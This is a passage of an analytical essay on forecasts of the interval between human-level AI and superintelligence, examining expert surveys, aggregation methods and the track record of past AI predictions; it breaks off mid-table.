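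People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute that last step. Tadepalli describes them as arguing that factors outside AI research, such as the need to collect data in other fields, delay the move from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. The AI Futures Model treats the step as a continuation of the same research and describes its translation of research skill into general skill as very rough. METR's report doesn't cover the step. In the Forethought conversation, Davidson considers two possible obstacles, missing data and AI that excels in the lab but not in the real world, and argues that neither would stop an explosion.

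For the interval from human-level to superhuman AI, this disagreement may matter more than the one over Anthropic's pace. If Davidson is right, TED-AI could follow SAR within months. If those with longer forecasts are right, the interval would last as long as it takes to gather data outside AI research, and a larger m would do little to shorten it.

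## Surveys and panels asked about milestones and the gaps between them

Models of the step from human-level to superhuman AI come from a few small teams, while surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of other researchers. Several surveys since 2012 have asked directly how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Typical answers imply roughly 15 to 25 years, compared with months or a few years in the fastest models. Subtracting the forecast date for one milestone from the date for a later one also gives an interval, but it can be one that no respondent believes.

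### Subtracting one median from another

In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel used a paper questionnaire to ask 21 participants at an AGI conference when they expected a series of milestones up to superhuman AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI reaching three of these milestones: 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize.

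The intervals halve from ten years to five, which would put the limiting date at 2050. But if the Turing test date were 2038 instead of 2040, the second interval would be 0.875 times the first, and the limiting date would be 2094. The estimates are round numbers from 21 people, so they can't support either date.

There is also a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Here are three invented respondents.

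| Respondent | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2060 | 30 years |
| B | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| C | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |
| Median | 2040 | 2051 | 1 year |

The two median dates are eleven years apart, but the median respondent expects an interval of one year, and no respondent expects eleven. A survey therefore has to ask respondents about the interval directly to find out what they expect.

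### How soon after human-level AI?

In surveys in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of its arrival, and within 30 years.

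The survey went to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 responses. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

| Group | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied median interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
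| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 23 years |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 9 years |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 26 years |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 15 years |

The last column assumes that the chance of superintelligence arriving is the same in every year after HLMI. The chance that it has arrived within n years is then

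1 − e^(−λn)

where λ is the yearly rate. Setting λ to match the 30-year answer also reproduces the two-year answer to within about a percentage point, except for the philosophy group, where it gives 6% instead of 10%. So the answers show little sign that respondents as a group expected an intelligence explosion, which would concentrate the chance in the first few years.

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, which is true of their combined sample. But 42% of the answers came from people who had attended the AGI conferences, and this group expected by far the shortest interval. They had chosen to attend meetings about building AGI, which Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. The most-cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 50%.

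### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, polling people who have published at leading AI venues. It defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do, as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, respondents should consider only whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

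| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the first two surveys, but the expected wait shortened because six years had passed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the wait at 37 years, down from 45. The date then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

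The surveys also ask what would happen after HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports these median probabilities.

| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
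| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Another question set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 41% to 60% chance that this argument was broadly correct.

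If the yearly chance is constant, a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI implies a median interval of about 23 years between the two. Respondents thought explosive technological progress was more likely than vastly superhuman AI at both dates. These answers are consistent if they imagined a very large number of AI systems, each only somewhat better than people.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' answers about what follows HLMI hardly changed, although their forecasts for HLMI itself moved a lot. The stable answers may reflect a settled view of the interval, but guesses would probably have stayed the same too, because nothing that happened in those years gave researchers direct evidence about how fast AI would improve after HLMI. The medians are also the round numbers that people tend to choose when they are unsure.

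AI Impacts' respondents gave a lower chance of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI than Müller and Bostrom's combined sample did. AI Impacts' stricter definition of HLMI should have shortened the interval, since an AI that already beats people at every task has less left to improve. The groups are different, so this is only weak evidence that respondents pay little attention to the exact starting point.

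Most respondents in 2023 said that their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. This is weak evidence of acceleration, because the median respondent had worked in the area for only five years and people may remember recent advances better than older ones, as they may with historical milestones.

For the other question, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of each research input. On average, they thought progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and that halving researchers' effort would have had one of the smallest effects. If they are right, adding millions of AI researchers would speed up progress less than an intelligence explosion requires. However, Grace and colleagues suspect some respondents misunderstood the question, because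 unusually many answered 0% or 100%.

### Sixty-nine years between two descriptions of nearly the same event

In the 2023 survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Treating these as milestones on a single timeline would imply that AI needs 69 years to go from doing every task to doing every job.

This makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. By these definitions, FAOL should come at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier.

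Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over.
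- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered the FAOL question with the date when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The second explanation seems the most natural, because anyone who has just named the hardest job to automate will still be thinking of it when they estimate a date for automating every job.

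The occupations that respondents named also show that many AI researchers expect work like their own to be among the last that machines take over. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. In models of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI research is automated early.

The gap also shrank between surveys, from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, even though the definitions stayed the same.

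If wording alone can put forecasts for two nearly identical events 69 years apart, it can easily create or hide a shorter gap between two different events. For example, respondents in 2023 expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042, five years before HLMI. This five-year gap is an unreliable estimate of the time between automating AI research and automating everything else, because the possible error from wording is many times larger.

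### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. It asks the other half for the chance that it will arrive within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. People with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both, but in 2023 answers to the first version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate.

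The surveys by AI Impacts and by Müller and Bostrom asked for the chance of superintelligence within a fixed number of years after HLMI, the wording that produces later dates for HLMI itself. If the effect is as strong for superintelligence, asking how many years it would take could cut the implied interval from 23 years to about 12.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers to the 2023 survey.

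| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

The analyst turns answers like these into one headline date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves.

The combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced AI Impacts' fitted curves with curves that matched every answer exactly. AI Impacts had used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable constants and so can't generally pass through three points. Some of the fits were very poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

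The method of combining the curves matters more. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Adamczewski also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as answers to two versions of the same question.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
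| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper gives 2116 for the middle FAOL figure.)

The year 2843 comes from averaging sharply divided forecasts. For dates around 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents thinks FAOL will almost certainly have arrived, and another thinks it almost certainly won't have. The average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents give a chance near zero.

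The same split can make the 50% date jump. Suppose four out of ten people are sure FAOL will arrive in 2060 and six are sure it will arrive in 2200. Both the average and the median reach 50% in 2200. If two people switch from 2200 to 2060, both measures reach 50% in 2060. The 50% date could therefore have moved 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys without most researchers changing their forecasts by nearly that much.

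Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is better than the average. Pooling is better justified because it stops people from quoting whichever date they prefer. Adamczewski found that, of seven recent articles that reported either date, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions). LEAP asks many of the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether opinions changed or different people answered.

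The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

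The survey asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, and then for the year they would first do so, assuming that this happened. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the median answers gives an overall chance of agreement of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057.

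The AGI forecast is also for when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which might be years after it arrives. That delay would make any interval between AGI and superintelligence look shorter than it was. In an earlier wave, the institute had described forecasts of how many panelists would choose a scenario as if they were probabilities of the scenario itself. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it corrected the report after criticism. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. An expert could give that answer while being certain that most panelists would not choose that scenario.

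The median expert's answers to two other LEAP questions imply that growth in AI time horizons would slow after 2026. When the survey began, the best AI model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would take at least 29 months. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028.

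Taken together, the experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown, although perhaps few of the experts meant to forecast one. They may have found it easier to extend a trend for eight months than for four years. The first forecast already looked cautious before the survey closed, because METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

None of these questions covers the time from AGI to superintelligence. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about that interval, starting from "weak" AGI. Asking directly avoids the subtraction problem, but the low starting bar lengthens the interval by including time that AI Impacts would count as before HLMI.

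### Would AI as good as top researchers triple the pace?

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the mechanism behind shrinking intervals. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. They also said how their estimates would change if AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027.

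Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The AI Futures Model also tracks effective compute.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition brought the two groups' forecasts close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. Scores above human level on day-long research tasks made little difference to the forecasts, since many participants expected those scores by 2027 anyway. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

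The 20% estimate looks low for an outcome that many models treat as a likely result of automating research, partly because of the deadline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so if AI matched top researchers late in 2027, the acceleration would have to be fast enough to make up for the slower months before it. The answers don't show what either group expected by 2035.

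Experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI, but superforecasters were split. Experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and the two groups still differed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration.

METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and unrepresentative and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' record in other fields doesn't show who is right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts had.

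### Opinion about events without precedent

Forecasters usually improve by making many similar predictions and finding out which were right. Nobody has had this practice with the interval after human-level AI. AI researchers know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting.

Averaging many rough guesses can produce a good estimate if people's errors are independent and cancel out. But if a question pushes everyone towards later dates, adding respondents won't remove the error. In 2023, with 1,714 answers about HLMI, the difference between asking for a year and asking for a probability was still 17 years.

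Survey results also depend on who responds. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a 2025 survey expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030. AI Impacts' respondents had given 2047 for HLMI, which also includes physical tasks. People who already expect AI to move quickly may be more likely to volunteer forecasts, and the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may similarly attract optimists about the field.

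Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about unreleased models, but they have also chosen to work at companies that are betting on rapid progress.

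Expertise seems to help most in forecasting steps that resemble past progress, and least in forecasting the interval that a singularity timeline depends on. The surveys do refute claims that the typical researcher expects superintelligence within two years of HLMI or dismisses an intelligence explosion. The typical researcher gives the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being right.

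Müller and Bostrom, like AI Impacts, asked about only one interval after HLMI. Calculating a ratio between intervals requires at least two, so even perfectly reliable answers to their questions couldn't support a limiting date. A survey could ask how long AI would take to become ten times as productive as the best human research teams, and how long it would then take to become a hundred times as productive. If most respondents gave a shorter time for the second step, that would at least show that they expect the intervals to shrink.

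## How past forecasts have scored

Many forecasts about AI have come due, though nobody can yet check survey respondents' predictions about the years after human-level AI. To grade a forecast, someone has to restate it as a claim that will be true or false on a known date and decide what evidence would settle it, preferably before that date.

### Rules for grading

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and grades it every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explains his date labels. "BY" a year means something will happen by then, and "NET" means it will happen no earlier than that year. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050.

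A forecast that something will happen "by" a certain date can be confirmed as soon as it happens, but can't be proved wrong until the date passes. A "no earlier than" forecast is the reverse, since it can fail at any time before its date but can't be confirmed until then. Scoring forecasts before all their dates have passed therefore favors "by" forecasts, because the ones that came true early already count as hits, while the ones that will fail don't yet count as misses.

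A scoring rule also has to match the claim being scored. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they did within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that hospitals still needed radiologists, but not whether software read scans better than they did, which is what Hinton predicted would happen within five years.

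Some forecasts can't be scored because the measure they rely on is dropped before the forecast date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people about the coming year. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could grade the answers.

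A hit rate also means little unless readers have some idea of how hard the predictions were. The engineer Dan Luu, who graded a range of well-known predictors, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan had mostly taken the other side of other people's rash bets. Grading the parts of a prediction separately can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer grader marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives 50% for a prediction that most people would call wrong.

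The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Forecasters who grade themselves have an interest in the result, but publishing the rules helps, and readers can look up the report's justification for each verdict.

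### The predictions people remember

Famous predictions are a poor sample of past forecasts because their boldness helped make them famous. Open Philanthropy traced several to their sources, including one by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so it isn't clear that he was forecasting human-level AI, as writers who quote him often suggest.

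In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group had been proven wrong by 1992. The largest group's forecast, which put the date after 2022, looks rather good now but is rarely quoted.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases in detail, including Kurzweil's. Case studies like these can show how a forecaster went wrong, but not how often forecasters in general go wrong.

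### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is unusually useful for checking forecasts because it contains well over a hundred dated predictions, which several people have graded.

| Graders | Predictions | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same set | 30% |
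| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counts 115 of his predictions as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. His 86% success rate combines the first two groups. "Essentially correct" predictions had not come true, but he thought they would within a few years. He considers this label fair because he made the predictions by decade.

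For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, split Kurzweil's chapter of predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. The first group, of nine volunteers, rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a separate website, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

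The graders disagree mostly about what the wording of a prediction means. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly come embedded in clothing and jewelry. He counts this as correct, citing phones in pockets, music players pinned to blouses, and hearing aids. A reader who pictured a computer woven into a jacket would mark it false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also discusses how hard his predictions are to pin down.

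Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own forecasts. That seems right, though "acceptable" is a guess, because nobody knows how well an informed person writing in the late 1990s would have scored.

The 2019 predictions did worse. In the later exercise, which Armstrong also organized, the volunteers rated 12% true, another 12% weakly true, and about half plainly false. They agreed unanimously on just five statements, all false and all about lifelike virtual presence and touch. The most accurate statement was that a human underclass would still exist. One reader who had looked at both sets thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, and had done much better on software. (Two statements about remote teaching and meetings were false in 2019 and true in 2020, because of the pandemic.)

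Falling accuracy could mean that everything Kurzweil predicts arrives about ten years late, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. The 2019 chapter would come true around 2029 in the first case and around 2039 in the second. A fixed delay would not change the intervals between milestones on a singularity timeline, but if everything takes twice as long, every interval doubles.

His allowance for near misses causes a similar problem. In the invented series at the start, moving the third milestone from 2068 to 2069 moved the limiting date by half a century. With a few years' leeway either way, we can judge whether a technology arrived, but not whether the intervals are shrinking.

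### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. When a forecaster dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

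The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts fifty years apart were common. The most common predictions fell 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, including 21 of the 62 labeled as expert and 13 of the other 33. The paper concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and it became a standard citation for that claim.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether the prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good, Brooks and Moravec all appeared in both groups, so the study was partly comparing them with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong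 produced a new breakdown.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years. The data are sparse, though, and don't show which group is more accurate.

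The paper also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly named in 2007. Kelly's version holds that people tend to predict that a favorable technology will arrive at the latest moment they could still live to see it. The idea goes back to Pattie Maes of MIT, who listed colleagues' public predictions of when people would upload their minds to computers and found that the dates fell at about the colleagues' seventieth birthdays. Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancies for the forecasters behind 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

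That is good evidence against the strict law. It is weaker evidence against the looser suspicion that people prefer dates they will live to see, because a thirty-year-old forecaster can choose almost any date in the next fifty years and still expect to be alive. Schmidhuber, who would like to see 2040, may well have this preference, but we can't tell from the date.

Good's forecasts are a better example of a date that stays about twenty years away. In 1959 his central guess for a useful artificial brain was 20 years. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive development in science would come in 1978, 16 years ahead, and in 1970 he estimated that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994, 24 years ahead. Recent forecasts don't follow this pattern. The AI Impacts surveys put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, so the wait shortened by 21 years in seven years.

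By 2012, fifteen of the predicted dates had passed, and all fifteen predictions had failed. Any date that passes before AI arrives must be wrong, and the predictions that might be right are still open. The failures also had to come from people who expected AI fairly soon, since someone who wrote "in a hundred years" in 1960 can't have failed yet. The record therefore shows that some people were too early, but not how early the typical forecaster was.

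### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a year or two can be checked much sooner, and lately most of them have been too cautious. In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
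| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

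Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were already higher than most people's. Three of his five formal forecasts are within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He did better on time horizons, which he expected to reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

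Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the recent underestimates were of AI's capabilities and revenue, not its effects on the whole economy.

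*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on LEAP's first results, includes each survey question and its results. This makes the panel's record easier to check than most, because nobody can quietly reinterpret a question later.

The underestimates go back further than Todd's review. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions on topics ranging from bioweapons to solar power. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists three tests on which this happened: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge)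 and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, though, that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. One likely reason is that people who predict elections and wars well learn to expect less change than the headlines suggest, and that habit has recently made their AI forecasts less accurate.

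### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest forecasting error in Todd's review was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, AI reached this milestone less than two years after the survey, instead of the roughly thirty years the researchers expected.

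Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict something like it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala argued that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, but not when it needs a new insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

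The researchers' earlier forecasts were better. The 2016 survey covered 32 milestones, and about six years later, after ChatGPT arrived, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts as a whole "just right". So AI researchers don't always underestimate their field, although their 2024 forecast for mathematics looked far too late within two years.

### Forecasters who were about right

Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. They did better than Todd's review might suggest.

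| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. The forecasters had volunteered through a newsletter and social media and expected fast progress. Half of them thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. Progress that year was fast, which favored their forecasts, but they still predicted only a little over half of the actual revenue.

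People in the group who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two camps were about equally accurate. The later-date camp did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. A good record of forecasting next year's benchmark scores therefore gives little reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI. This may be partly because the camps disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think the tests leave out most of what a human worker does.

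### Forecasts that came too early

The AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression from Todd. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted one as correct. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast, in a bet with Paul Christiano, that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold.

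The four misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to write 90% of code. Anthropic reported that the share of its own code written by AI passed 90% in September 2026. That figure covers only one company, but Amodei's forecast seems to have been wrong mainly about timing.

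The Ledger aims to log the "loudest" predictions, which rarely forecast modest progress. Its five verdicts are also too few for a meaningful percentage. Its one-in-five result therefore doesn't contradict Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, since the two cover different people.

The verdict on Altman's forecast also depends on the wording. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that coding agents would function "more like employees" in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that passage fairly accurate.

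The AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its AI 2027 scenario measured how fast events were moving compared with the forecast. If a change forecast to take twelve months takes sixteen, the pace is 0.75x. The quantitative measures averaged about 0.65x. SWE-bench scores were well behind, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 when the scenario had forecast 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with a forecast of $18 billion.

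The average depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting each one separately, instead of averaging within categories first, gives a mean of 0.75x the scenario's pace and a median of 0.84x. Progress on time horizons was 1.04x the pace of the trajectory the team had meant to publish, but 0.66x the pace of the one it published, which contained an error. In August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

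This is a strong result for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. The forecasters graded themselves, but they would not have chosen a score below 1x if they had wanted to look prescient.

### Three kinds of record

These scores belong to three different records, and only the first has much in it.

| Kind of forecast | How many have come due | Result |
|---|---|---|
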